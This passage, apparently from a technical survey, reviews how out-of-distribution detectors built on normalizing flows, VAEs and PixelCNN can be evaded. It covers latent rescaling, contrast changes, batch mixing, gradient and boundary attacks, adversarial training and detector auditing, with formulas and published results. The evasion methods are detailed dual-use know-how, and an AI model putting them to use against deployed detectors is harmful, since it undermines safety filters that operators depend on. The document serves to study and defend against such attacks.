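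For language models, the categories are tokens, the words or pieces of words that a text is split into. Le Lan and Dinh list several arbitrary choices that affect probabilities, including tokenization, lemmatization (which merges forms such as "run" and "running"), and even the choice of language. Suppose two models give a sentence the same log-probability of −24, but one splits it into 6 tokens and the other into 12. A detector that averages over tokens would give the sentence an NLL of 4 under the first model and 2 under the second. Whether either value is unusual depends on how the same tokenizer splits ordinary sentences, so an attacker could look for spellings or rare words that the tokenizer splits differently from ordinary text.

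## Do simple changes such as contrast adjustment evade the detectors?

Doubling the contrast of house-number pictures can make them score as more typical than real CIFAR-10 pictures on a typicality test. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested this change and adjusting the length of the latent vector in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*. The latest version of the paper, by Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2020), adds an author and is retitled *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models*. This is a different group from Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who attribute the reversal to estimation error.

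### Rescaling the latent vector

To rescale an image x, the attacker runs it through the flow, gives the latent vector the typical length √d, and runs the flow backwards:

$$x' = f^{-1}\left(\sqrt{d}\,\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}\right)$$

Suppose a picture's 768-dimensional latent vector has a length of 20. Its latent log-density is −905.7, which is 184 above average. Multiplying every coordinate by 1.386 brings the length to 27.7 and the log-density to −1,089.7, which is the average.

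Zhang and colleagues rescaled the latent vectors of handwritten digits and printed letters, using a Glow trained on the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST. The decoded images still showed clear digits and letters. Rescaling keeps a vector's direction, which seems to determine most of what the picture shows, whereas a large random rotation would have destroyed the digits and letters. They also fitted a Gaussian to the latent vectors of letters under a CIFAR-10 model, and new vectors drawn from it decoded to blurred images that looked like letters. Length matters too, since shrinking such vectors gradually made the decoded images more like the training data.

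Rescaling latent vectors to exactly the typical length defeats the test that flags vectors far from that length. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of exactly 0% on every pair of datasets. Genuine vectors differ slightly from the typical length (by about 0.56 on average for a 768-dimensional Gaussian), so the test rates every altered image as less anomalous than every genuine one. An operator could also flag lengths that are too close to typical, but the attacker could then draw each length at random from the genuine lengths, which would bring the AUROC to about 50%.

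An image that passes this test may still fail a test based on the full log-density. The Glow models in these experiments have 3,072 latent coordinates, and the length test uses only the 768 from the last stage of the network. Rescaling those 768 doesn't control the contribution of the other 2,304, and in many flows it also changes the volume term. Rescaling all the coordinates produced similar pictures, so an attacker has some freedom to adjust the other 2,304.

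### Changing the contrast

Contrast adjustment works on the pixels directly. The usual formula moves each pixel value x towards or away from a middle value m:

$$x' = m + k\,(x - m)$$

A factor k above 1 makes light areas lighter and dark areas darker, while a factor below 1 fades the picture towards plain grey. Fading raises the log-likelihood and sharpening the contrast lowers it, for the reasons that make smooth, low-variance images score highly. For each pair of datasets, Zhang and colleagues chose a factor that made the scores of the unrelated images overlap with those of the in-distribution images. They then ran the typicality test on batches of 5 and 10:

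| Glow trained on | Unrelated images | Contrast factor | AUROC before, batches of 5 | AUROC after, batches of 5 | AUROC after, batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.0 | 98.6% | 33.5% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 0.3 | 100% | 28.4% | 23.5% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 100% | 31.6% | 25.0% |
| SVHN | CelebA (faces) | 0.08 | 100% | 50.7% | 55.2% |
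| SVHN | Uniform noise | 0.008 | 100% | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST (letters) | 0.005 | 77.5% | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (digits) | 10 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 95.8% |

The digits are the exception. Their scores were too high, and adding contrast can lower a score only while the picture has room for more. The digits are already almost entirely black and white, so multiplying their contrast by 10 can do little more than sharpen the grey edges of the strokes.

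### What an AUROC below 50% means here

An AUROC of 33.5% means that the altered house numbers scored as more anomalous than genuine CIFAR-10 batches in only about a third of comparisons. Matching the average score would not by itself produce an AUROC this low, because altered batches with the same average and spread as the genuine ones would give 50%.

It falls lower when the altered scores are more tightly bunched. Suppose both kinds of batch average are normally distributed around the training average, with standard deviation σ_Q for the altered batches and σ_P for the genuine ones. The typicality test then has an AUROC of

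$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sigma_P}$$

If the altered scores vary half as much as the genuine ones, the AUROC is 29.5%. The 13.5% for faded noise would correspond to scores that vary about a fifth as much as the genuine ones. This is plausible because pictures of random noise are statistically very similar, while real photographs range from plain to busy.

Larger batches do not improve detection in most of these cases. Under the same assumptions, the AUROC would not depend on batch size, because both spreads shrink together. In five of the seven rows, the AUROC fell as batches grew, which suggests that the altered images were closer to the training average than new genuine images. This can happen because a model usually fits its training images slightly better than new ones. For faces under the house-number model, the AUROC rose from 50.7% to 55.2%, so the factor of 0.08 probably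 left a small difference in average score that larger batches made easier to detect.

An operator who knew about the attack could flag batches whose average is too close to normal. That rule would also reject the most ordinary genuine batches, and an attacker could avoid it by varying the contrast factor from image to image.

### What the attacker needs to know

Zhang and colleagues say that both manipulations work without knowledge of the model's parameters. For latent rescaling, this is true only in the sense that the attacker doesn't have to read the network's weights. The attacker must still be able to run both the encoder f and its inverse, and someone who can only submit images and see whether the detector accepts them can do neither. They could train their own flow on similar data and rescale latent vectors in that model, but a length that is typical in one model may not be typical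 in another.

Contrast adjustment needs much less. Any photo editor can do it, and a single contrast factor worked for a whole dataset of 10,000 images. But Zhang and colleagues found that factor by comparing scores from the model under attack. An attacker without access to scores would have to guess, or submit the same pictures at different contrasts until some got through. This search could be short, because the attacker needs to find only one number.

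Using a single contrast factor for the whole dataset is also a weak version of the attack. An attacker who can see the detector's scores could choose a factor for each picture, bringing every score close to the target, not just the average of a batch. The published figures may therefore understate how well such an attacker could evade a detector by adjusting contrast.

### Does the picture survive?

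The attack on the CIFAR-10 model is the most worrying result in the table because a house number with twice the contrast should still be easy to read. Doubling the contrast may remove some light and dark details as pixel values hit the limits of 0 and 255, but digits usually stand out more at higher contrast. Faces at a factor of 0.3 would look faded but recognisable, since about 77 of the 256 brightness levels remain.

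The smaller contrast factors are harder to use. At 0.12, the CIFAR-10 pictures keep about 31 levels, so they look pale and foggy. At 0.005, the range from black to white shrinks to 1.3 levels. If the software stores pixels as whole numbers, a letter differs from its background by only one or two levels out of 255, so a person would see a plain grey square.

A program could still recover the shape of the letter by stretching the contrast again, and could recover the entire picture if the detector accepts unrounded decimals. This helps an attacker who controls the software that receives the image, or who knows that it normalises contrast automatically. It would not help someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter and in front of people. An adversarial pattern added to the picture would fade by the same factor, so it might no longer fool the classifier.

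The drop from 100% to 13.5% shows that the test accepts nearly uniform grey squares when trained on house numbers. This is a real weakness, but it doesn't show that an attacker can disguise anything useful this way, because uniform noise has no content to preserve. The experiments measured only detection, not whether people or classifiers could still use the altered images.

### Mixing two kinds of images in a batch

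A batch can also look ordinary without any change to its images. Zhang and colleagues shuffled together 5,000 images of house numbers and 5,000 of faces, then divided them into batches. Under the CIFAR-10 model, the typicality test had an AUROC of 60.8% on mixed batches of five, compared with 98.6% for house numbers alone and 100% for faces alone.

The deviations probably cancelled out in the average. House numbers scored too high. Faces probably scored too low, since Zhang and colleagues had to reduce the faces' contrast to match CIFAR-10. A random batch of five often contains more of one kind than the other, which leaves an imbalance the test can detect. A batch of ten tends to be more evenly mixed, and the AUROC fell to 52.8%, even though larger batches normally make a typicality test stronger.

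Under the house-number model, faces and CIFAR-10 pictures both score too low, so their deviations don't cancel when the two are mixed, and the typicality test still had an AUROC of 100%. Under a model of faces, the AUROC was 20.7% for a mixture of house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures, but it was even lower, at 7.2%, for CIFAR-10 pictures alone. Zhang and colleagues add that the face model scored its training images and new faces differently, which puts the typicality test at an unfair disadvantage.

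The effect also depends on the model. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the scores of faces and CIFAR-10 pictures largely overlapped under their flows, so faces would offset house numbers less with those models. Mixing does not help against a detector that scores each image separately.

### Variational autoencoders and likelihood ratios

Contrast adjustment also worked on variational autoencoders, and with milder changes. Zhang and colleagues trained small ones, with 8 to 32 latent dimensions, and ran the typicality test on larger batches:

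| Autoencoder trained on | Unrelated images | Contrast factor | Batch size | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (digits) | 0.4 | 10 | 100% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | CelebA (faces) | 0.7 | 10 | 100% | 39.9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 10 | 100% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 1.5 | 25 | 99.8% | 60.0% |

Pictures should remain recognisable at all of these factors, so the concern about grey squares does not apply. For the house numbers, doubling the batch size to 50 lowered the AUROC further, to 53.6%.

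The general rule that fading raises the score holds in both tables, but an attacker who doesn't know the type of model may not know whether the score needs to rise or fall. Under the FashionMNIST Glow, digits scored too high and needed ten times more contrast to approach the normal range. Under the autoencoder, they scored too low and needed less than half their original contrast.

The evidence on likelihood ratios is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues state that contrast adjustment can affect likelihood ratios too, but they did not test the ratio method of Ren and colleagues. They left it out because Ren and colleagues had published no results for flows, and because Serrà and colleagues had interpreted their own complexity-corrected score as a likelihood ratio and reported better results with it. That score corrects the likelihood for the image's compressed size, to remove the advantage that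 simple images otherwise have.

Reducing the contrast did not generally evade the complexity-corrected score. Zhang and colleagues tested images one at a time with a Glow model trained on house numbers. When they multiplied the contrast of CIFAR-10 pictures by 0.12, the score's AUROC rose from 43.8% to 75.3%. With reduced contrast, it also rose from 78.7% to 99.6% for small ImageNet pictures, and fell slightly for faces, from 83.1% to 81.4%. They chose the contrast factors to match the ordinary likelihood, so a different factor might work better against the corrected score. Their implementation of the score was also weaker than the original, reaching 80.7% for a CIFAR-10 model tested on house numbers, where Serrà and colleagues reported 95.0%.

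Zhang and colleagues report that the typicality test averaged 64.6% on batches of five across all their batch experiments with flows, with and without alterations. Their own detector, which tests for correlations between latent coordinates, averaged 98.1%.

### When ordinary processing changes the score

Ordinary processing can shift scores in the same way without an attacker. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a continuous flow on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They used two-second segments with 19 channels and 100 measurements per second. The main dataset, TUAB, contains hospital recordings from more than 2,300 people, which neurologists have labelled normal or abnormal.

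Bomatter and Gouk then altered the test recordings in ways that can happen by accident. In one case, they resampled a signal to 200 measurements per second but kept the usual number of measurements, so the segment covered only one second. In a model built for 100 measurements per second, a brain rhythm of 10 cycles per second is then processed as one of 5, and the whole signal appears smoother. They say such mismatches are common, for example when researchers evaluate an existing EEG model on recordings from elsewhere.

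The resampled signals got higher likelihoods than the originals, and the strongest resampling gave the highest. Within the unaltered data, completely flat segments scored highest and segments with large electrical disturbances scored lowest, which is the same pattern as in images. The one-sided detector got worse at spotting resampled signals as the model was trained on more data.

Four detectors used the same flow. Besides the likelihood and the single-input typicality test, Bomatter and Gouk tried DoSE, which checks whether the log-likelihood, the latent density and the volume term each have common values, and Signal in the Noise, which tests whether the latent vector looks like Gaussian noise. Their AUROCs on TUAB were:

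| Change to the recording | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled to 125 per second | 36.9% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 94.7% |
| Resampled to 150 per second | 27.5% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 98.1% |
| Resampled to 200 per second | 14.3% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 98.9% |
| Frequencies above 45 Hz weakened | 46.1% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 82.2% |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 1.6% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
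| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 36.7% | 54.6% | 54.4% | 87.2% |
| Two channels swapped | 60.7% | 52.1% | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| All channels shuffled | 82.3% | 72.6% | 74.8% | 94.2% |
| Voltages measured relative to one electrode (Cz) | 95.0% | 93.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |

The typicality test catches strong smoothing because the scores become much too high. It misses mild smoothing because the shift is small compared with the normal variation between recordings. Moderate changes are therefore the most likely to evade the test, even without tuning. DoSE offers little protection in these cases on TUAB. It did better on a second dataset, CAUEEG, reaching 76.0% for the mildest resampling and 96.5% for the strongest, compared with 58.7% and 90.6% for typicality.

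Detectors based on a classifier's outputs did poorly. On TUAB signals with the strongest resampling, four such methods had AUROCs between 37.7% and 52.2%. A fifth method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the classifier's internal features lie from those of known classes. It reached 65.4% on the same signals but only 28.5% when Bomatter and Gouk weakened frequencies below 8 Hz.

Missing these signals leads to more classification errors. The classifier that separates normal from abnormal recordings was correct on 80.5% of unaltered segments but on only 67.5% when half the segments had been resampled to 200 measurements per second. This implies an accuracy of about 54.5% on the resampled half, hardly better than guessing. When Signal in the Noise filtered the inputs, with a threshold meant to reject 1% of genuine segments, accuracy on the accepted segments was 80.7%. Rejecting segments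 on which the classifier was unsure raised accuracy from 67.5% to only 69.3%.

Bomatter and Gouk applied each change separately. Resampling raises likelihoods, while measuring voltages relative to a single electrode lowers them, so a recording with both problems could have a typical likelihood. The typicality test might then miss the two errors together even if it would have caught either one alone.

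## How are evading inputs searched for, and does adversarial training stop them?

Contrast adjustment has only one setting to tune. An attacker who can compute the gradient of a detector's score can instead adjust every pixel separately, and many tiny adjustments can add up to a large change in the score. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) attacked Glow and RealNVP this way in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*. They found that training on attacked images makes a flow much less sensitive, but they measured this only for attacks that make normal images look anomalous. Whether the same training stops evasion is still largely untested.

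### Gradient search on a score

Suppose an image x scores too low to pass. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \log p(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lvert x'_i - x_i \rvert \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

The bound ε keeps the change small enough to overlook. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, ε = 8 lets each value move by up to 8 levels. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method behind one of the classifier attacks described earlier, finds an approximate solution by repeating the update

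$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(x' + a \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla \log p(x'))\right)$$

Each round moves every pixel value by a small step a in the direction that raises the score. The clip operation then keeps each value within ε of its original. Replacing the plus with a minus lowers the score instead.

Pope and colleagues use this search both to raise the scores of anomalous inputs, which helps them evade a one-sided detector, and to lower the scores of normal inputs, which causes false alarms. Under a two-sided test, either raising or lowering the score can help an input evade detection.

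The effects of the changes add up. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image can shift the log-density by 1 per pixel level, then moving all 3,072 values by 8 levels shifts it by 24,576, or 11.5 bits per dimension. The gap between CIFAR-10 and house numbers in the 2018 Glow experiment was only about 1.1 bits per dimension.

The search method isn't specific to density-based detectors. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), a very small change to a picture of a crab moved it from the centre of the in-distribution scores to the high end of the OOD scores, under a detector that otherwise worked well. *HALO* (2025) also describes attacks on detectors that use a classifier's outputs, both to make in-distribution inputs look OOD and to make OOD inputs look in-distribution.

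An attacker who can't compute gradients can estimate them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used SPSA, which randomly nudges every pixel value up or down, applies the opposite nudges to the original image, and compares the two resulting scores. Averaging many comparisons gives an approximate gradient. This takes far more evaluations than computing exact gradients, but it requires only the scores.

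### Glow and RealNVP under attack

Pope and colleagues' best-known example is a picture of a frog from CIFAR-10. Glow gave it an NLL of 1.6 bits per dimension. After changes of at most 8 levels per value, the NLL was 150, although the picture still showed a frog. Across the CIFAR-10 test set, changes of one level per value raised the average NLL from 3.4 to 6.3. The 8-level limit raised it to about 2 million, and a minority of images with enormous scores probably accounts for most of that average.

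RealNVP was also sensitive. With ε = 8, its average NLL on celebrity faces rose from 2.9 to 14.3 after 10 rounds and to 24.9 after 50, so the search had probably not yet found the worst case. Random noise of comparable size raised it only to 5.8. On LSUN bedroom photographs, 50 rounds raised the NLL from 2.7 to 19.8 and random noise raised it to 4.8, so the direction of the change matters much more than its size.

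The evidence for evasion is weaker. Pope and colleagues started from images of uniform noise and raised their likelihood under Glow. One image ended with an NLL of 4.2 under the CIFAR-10 model, which they consider comparable to normal images. That is 0.8 above the average for real CIFAR-10 images, but real images vary widely. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of CIFAR-10 test images had an NLL above 4.0 under a modified Glow. The two models differ, but 4.2 is plausibly within the normal range for real images.

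Pope and colleagues show these noise images as examples and report no detection rate for them. They show that a small change can greatly raise the score of meaningless noise, but an attacker trying to get a particular picture past the detector would also need to preserve its content.

### Why small changes matter so much

A linear flow can only produce a Gaussian distribution, and for a Gaussian the most damaging change has an exact formula. With mean μ and covariance matrix K, the log-density is

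$$\log p(x) = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\top}K^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

A step of length ε from the mean, along a direction in which the data have variance λ, lowers the log-density by ε²/(2λ). The model is therefore most sensitive along the direction in which the data vary least.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels follow a Gaussian distribution, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.98. The variance is 1.98 in the direction that lightens or darkens both equally, and 0.02 in the direction that lightens one and darkens the other by the same amount. Starting from the mean, a step of length 0.5 lowers the log-density by 0.06 in the first direction and by 6.25 in the second, almost a hundred times as much.

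To evade detection, the attacker reverses the step. If an unusual image differs from the mean by 1 along the low-variance direction, its log-density is 25 lower than at the mean. Halving that difference raises the log-density by 18.75. In photographs, low-variance directions are mostly fine contrasts between neighbouring pixels, so the search on a linear model would begin by removing fine texture. This agrees with the earlier finding that smoother pictures score higher. The gradients of a deep flow can also point to less obvious changes.

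### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training attacks the training images and then fits the model to the attacked versions. Pope and colleagues worked out its effect for a Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction. The attack that lowers the density most pushes each point straight away from the mean. Fitting the model to the pushed points leaves the mean where it was and multiplies the variance by 1 + α. If ε is in units of σ and there are n dimensions,

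$$\alpha = \frac{2\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \tilde{x} \rVert + \epsilon^2}{n}$$

where $\mathbb{E}\lVert \tilde{x} \rVert$ is the average length of a standard Gaussian sample.

For 768 dimensions and ε = 1, the average length is 27.7 and α is 0.073. Pope and colleagues compound this factor, so m rounds multiply the variance by (1 + α)^m, and about ten rounds double it. This assumes each round attacks fresh samples from the previous fit, with a budget that grows with that fit's standard deviation. If every round started from the clean data instead, the variance would stop at 1 + α.

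Doubling the variance halves the damage from an attack. An attack of length 1 lowers the log-density by 28.2 on average under the original model and by 14.1 under the wider one. The wider model also fits less well, with the average log-density of clean samples falling by 74.2. Pope and colleagues prove that, with high probability, enough rounds can push the damage below any chosen limit.

This does not help a detector, however, because the scores of clean samples also bunch together. Their standard deviation falls from 19.6 to 9.8, and the attack moves an input's score by 1.44 standard deviations under either model. The log-density still depends only on the distance from the mean, so after recalibration both the one-sided rule and the two-sided test classify every input as before. Adversarial training can improve a detector only if it changes the ranking of inputs, for example by widening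 the narrow directions more than the others.

Adversarial training also fails in the linear model when the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every input. Training on the shifted data moves the fitted mean but leaves the covariance unchanged, so a pattern of the same size is as harmful as before.

Deep flows have more freedom than a Gaussian. Pope and colleagues trained Glow in three ways: on clean images only, on attacked images only, and on equal numbers of both, which they call hybrid adversarial training. Attacks during training used ε = 8 and ten rounds. The table gives the average NLL in bits per dimension after attacks that try to raise it:

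| Largest change per value | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, attacked only | CIFAR-10, hybrid | Bedrooms, clean training | Bedrooms, attacked only | Bedrooms, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 27.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

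Hybrid training keeps the NLL of attacked images about as low as training on attacked images alone does, and it fits clean images much better. Compared with clean training, it raises the NLL of clean images by 0.2 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on bedrooms. On bedrooms, it also helped against attacks much larger than those used in training. At ε = 32, the NLL was 8.1 after hybrid training, compared with 36.4 after clean training.

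The remaining increase in NLL may be enough to cause a false alarm. At ε = 8, the NLL of CIFAR-10 images under the hybrid model rises by 2.3, about twice the gap between CIFAR-10 and house-number images in the 2018 experiment. Pope and colleagues report average likelihoods, but not how often a detector with a fixed threshold would be wrong.

None of these figures measures evasion. Hybrid training raises the density of clean and attacked normal images, but nothing in its objective lowers the density of altered outliers. Spreading density around the normal images might help an outlier that scores slightly too low to pass as normal. Pope and colleagues did not report running the likelihood-raising attack on the hybrid models, which would be needed to test this.

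### Fooling a classifier and its density check together

An attacker may need to pass the density check and make a classifier assign the wrong label. Some researchers hoped these two aims would conflict, because they thought adversarial examples lay in low-probability regions. Uesato and colleagues tested this with a PixelCNN (an autoregressive model) trained on CIFAR-10.

Ordinary PGD attacks on the classifier, with ε = 8, did produce images with low likelihood. A threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension caught 99.7% of them and rejected 1% of genuine images. But these attacks ignored the detector. Uesato and colleagues then minimised a combined objective:

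$$J_{\text{adv}}(x') + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{NLL}(x')$$

The term $J_{\text{adv}}$ becomes negative when the classifier assigns the wrong label, and λ sets the weight on the likelihood. With the same threshold, the detector now flagged none of the attacked images, which were misclassified and had higher likelihoods than the natural images they came from.

Uesato and colleagues point out that any attack gives only a lower limit on a detector's vulnerability, because a stronger search might find evading inputs that the attack missed. They call the gap between the measured and the true vulnerability "obscurity". A detection rate of 99.7% is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the attack never tried to raise the likelihood.

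A more accurate model might still solve the problem, but Fetaya and colleagues prove that high accuracy doesn't guarantee it. They study conditional generative models, which learn a separate density for each class and classify an input by the class under which it is most likely. Their counterexample uses two classes. In 768 dimensions it can work as follows:

- Almost all points of class A lie in a thin shell with a radius between 1 and 1.1. Fewer than one in 10^27 lie in the ball inside it.
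- Almost all points of class B lie in a shell with a radius between 2 and 3. Class B also has points in the inner ball, but only a hundredth as many as class A, so a point there is 99% likely to belong to A.
- The model is exact for B but spreads A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1. The inner ball makes up so little of that volume that the model puts far too little of A there and favours B by 100 to 1.

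The error is tiny by the usual measures, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence is close to zero in both directions. Yet almost half of all samples belong to class A and lie within 0.1 of the inner ball. An attacker can move them inside, where the model confidently gives the wrong label. This raises their density, so a one-sided detector accepts them. In this example the log-density rises by only 4.6, so a two-sided test would also miss the attack unless its upper limit were very close to the scores of ordinary class-A points.

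The counterexample shows that no general guarantee exists, not that every good model is vulnerable. In experiments with Glow on CIFAR-10, Fetaya and colleagues set the detector's threshold at 4.0 bits per dimension, which was so strict that it rejected 21.4% of genuine test images. A Carlini–Wagner attack that also penalised low likelihood produced undetected errors for only 3% to 6% of images, but the boundary attack succeeded on every image.

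The boundary attack needs only the system's final decision, not its gradients. It starts from a genuine image of the wrong class, which the detector accepts, and moves it towards the target image while checking that the system still accepts it and gives the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the attack counted as successful only if the final image was within a Euclidean distance of 33/255 of the target image. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, that distance is a change of about 0.6 per value on the 0–255 scale.

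The same attack never succeeded on MNIST's handwritten digits. Fetaya and colleagues traced the difference to the images that lie between two real ones, which they tested by blending pairs of images from different classes. Only 0.5% of 1,487 MNIST pairs had all their blends accepted by the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted every blend of all 1,179 pairs, and the blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than the real images. The detector therefore doesn't block the boundary attack on CIFAR-10, because it accepts every image along the attack's route.

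Placing the digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds caused the same failure, even though the model still classified 98% of the digits correctly. The backgrounds had made the whole image hard to model. The class also contributes very little to the likelihood. Ignoring the label lowers a ten-class model's log-likelihood by only log 10 ≈ 2.3 per image, while the scores are in the thousands.

These experiments are from 2018 and 2019, and later work has only partly followed them up. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, trained a flow-based classifier on ImageNet and added a two-sided typicality test. They report that immunity to attacks did not carry over to ImageNet, though the model could detect attacks. Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, claim that adding an attention mechanism lets a flow reliably detect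 outliers, including adversarial attacks. By Uesato and colleagues' standard, such claims are convincing only if the attacks also target the detector. No one appears to have published a repeat of the likelihood attacks on diffusion models, so how vulnerable their scores are is unknown.

### Aiming at the typical value

Maximising the likelihood can push the score so high that the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags the image. To pass that test, the attacker should minimise the distance from the average instead:

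$$\min_{x'} \; \left(-\log p(x') - H\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lvert x'_i - x_i \rvert \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

The gradient of this objective points along the same line as before. It raises the likelihood when the score is too low, lowers it when the score is too high, and is zero when the score equals the average.

Finding an altered image with average log-density is no harder than the original attack if that attack can push the log-density past the average. Suppose the original image x is below the average and the altered image x′ is above it. A flow's log-density is continuous, so it must equal the average somewhere on the straight line between x and x′. Every image on that line is also within the bound ε. Repeatedly halving the line locates such an image to within a millionth of the line's length in about 20 evaluations. This guarantees only the log-density,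 so an attacker who also needs a classifier to give a wrong label must check that it still does so for the new image.

No published experiment seems to have run this attack on a likelihood-based detector. The closest is Fetaya and colleagues' modified Carlini–Wagner attack, but its likelihood penalty drops to zero once the image passes the threshold, so going further does not reduce the loss. *AdvFlow* (2020) searches for small changes in a flow's latent space that produce adversarial images distributed like clean ones, but it targets a classifier rather than a likelihood test. Zhang and colleagues reached the typical range without gradients by doubling the contrast of house-number images.

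### Auditing a detector with generated outliers

An operator can also look for a detector's blind spots before anyone attacks. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, propose searching among plausible outliers for those a detector scores as most normal. They used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and searched three kinds of variation: geometric changes such as rotation and scaling (five settings); changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue (four settings); and new images from a generator trained on the outliers (64 settings).

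The search needs only the detector's scores. It proposes a small random change to the settings and keeps it if the image looks more normal to the detector. Sometimes it also keeps a change for the worse, which helps it escape from dead ends. The table gives the AUROC on celebrity faces for two density models with the one-sided score:

| Search | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 63.9% |
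| Pixel values, changes up to 0.01 of the range | 54.7% | 64.4% |
| Rotation, shift, scaling and shear | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Generated faces | 3.6% | 5.3% |

The pixel attack failed even after 20,000 steps. It had no access to gradients, and its budget was about 2.5 pixel levels. Pope and colleagues' results with gradients make it unlikely that the models are robust to such changes, so the failure probably reflects a weak search. By contrast, four colour settings were enough to defeat both models.

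The worst images were blurry, with large areas of a single colour. Many of them would probably score too high to pass a two-sided test. To audit such a test, the operator would have to search for images whose scores are closest to the average. The same procedure allows this search, but Yoon and colleagues did not try it.

They also tested adversarially trained detectors, including *ATOM* (2020), which trains a classifier on selected outliers and attacked images. Its AUROC on house numbers was 99.6% without a search and 99.2% under the pixel attack, but fell to 90.8% under geometric changes and 61.6% on generated house numbers. Adversarial training protected the detector mainly against the kind of change it had trained on. These figures are for a classifier, but there is no obvious reason why a flow trained on small pixel changes would generalise better.

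An audit that finds an image the detector wrongly accepts proves that the detector can be evaded. If the audit finds none, the detector may still fail on variations that the search could not reach or did not explore thoroughly. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect result would not guarantee that a detector catches every outlier.

### Severity sweeps

A severity sweep applies a known change, such as blur or noise, at increasing strengths. ATOM's evaluation includes common image corruptions as an attack that uses only the detector's outputs. Sweeps are easy to run and suit accidental changes. They should include mild levels, because the typicality test often missed mild changes in Bomatter and Gouk's brain recordings.

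Evaluating a two-sided test also requires closely spaced transformation strengths. Suppose the test accepts log-densities within 50 of the average, and five levels of blur put an image at −300, −100, +100, +300 and +500 relative to the average. The test flags all five, but it would accept some level of blur between the second and third, where the score is average. If each step changed the score by less than 100, the width of the accepted band, at least one level would fall inside the band.

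If a detector passes a fine sweep of one change, that change alone doesn't evade it on the tested inputs, but combinations of changes still might.

### Synthetic data with a known density

With real images, we can't tell whether a blind spot comes from the model or from the true density, because the true density is unknown. For the master's thesis *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior*, de Bruin (2024) therefore trained simple coupling-layer flows on correlated Gaussian data and compared their scores with the exact density on nearly 300 test distributions.

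Shrinking or widening the data left the flow's scores close to the true ones. Shifting the data made the flow overestimate the density. The most harmful combination was a small shift with a slight contraction. In 20 dimensions, shifting every coordinate by 0.25 and shrinking the spread to 75% of its original value gave scores that completely overlapped those of the training data.

De Bruin also tested a two-sided rule that accepted 97.5% of the training distribution. In 50 dimensions, when the test data had an entirely different mean and different correlations, the rule flagged 98% of outliers on average using the true density. It performed poorly using the flow's density, especially on outliers that varied less than the training data. When the test data were only slightly noisier and shifted, the rule flagged 38% with the true density and 2% with the flow's, which is no better than its false-alarm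 rate. These blind spots appear even without images or an elaborate architecture. They come from the model, since the true density would have revealed many of the same inputs.

Passing such an audit would show that a flow can learn the chosen distribution and assess the chosen departures from it, but not that it does so for photographs, whose structure is far more complicated. A more realistic version could treat a trained image model as the true distribution, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath did with Glow. Even a perfect density estimate wouldn't prevent every evasion, because the contracted and shifted Gaussian data constructed earlier pass a typicality test that uses the exact density.

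## Do additional statistics close the gaps?

The contracted and shifted Gaussian data pass a typicality test because the test reduces each input to one number. A detector can instead compute several numbers, or one that measures something other than density. Such detectors catch many changes that the typicality test misses, including most contrast adjustments, but each still accepts some inputs it should flag.

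### Looking for correlation

Wang and colleagues designed the outliers that repeat one pair of latent coordinates, which a test of latent length can't detect. They propose detecting these outliers with a white-noise test, which checks whether values in a sequence are correlated with later ones.

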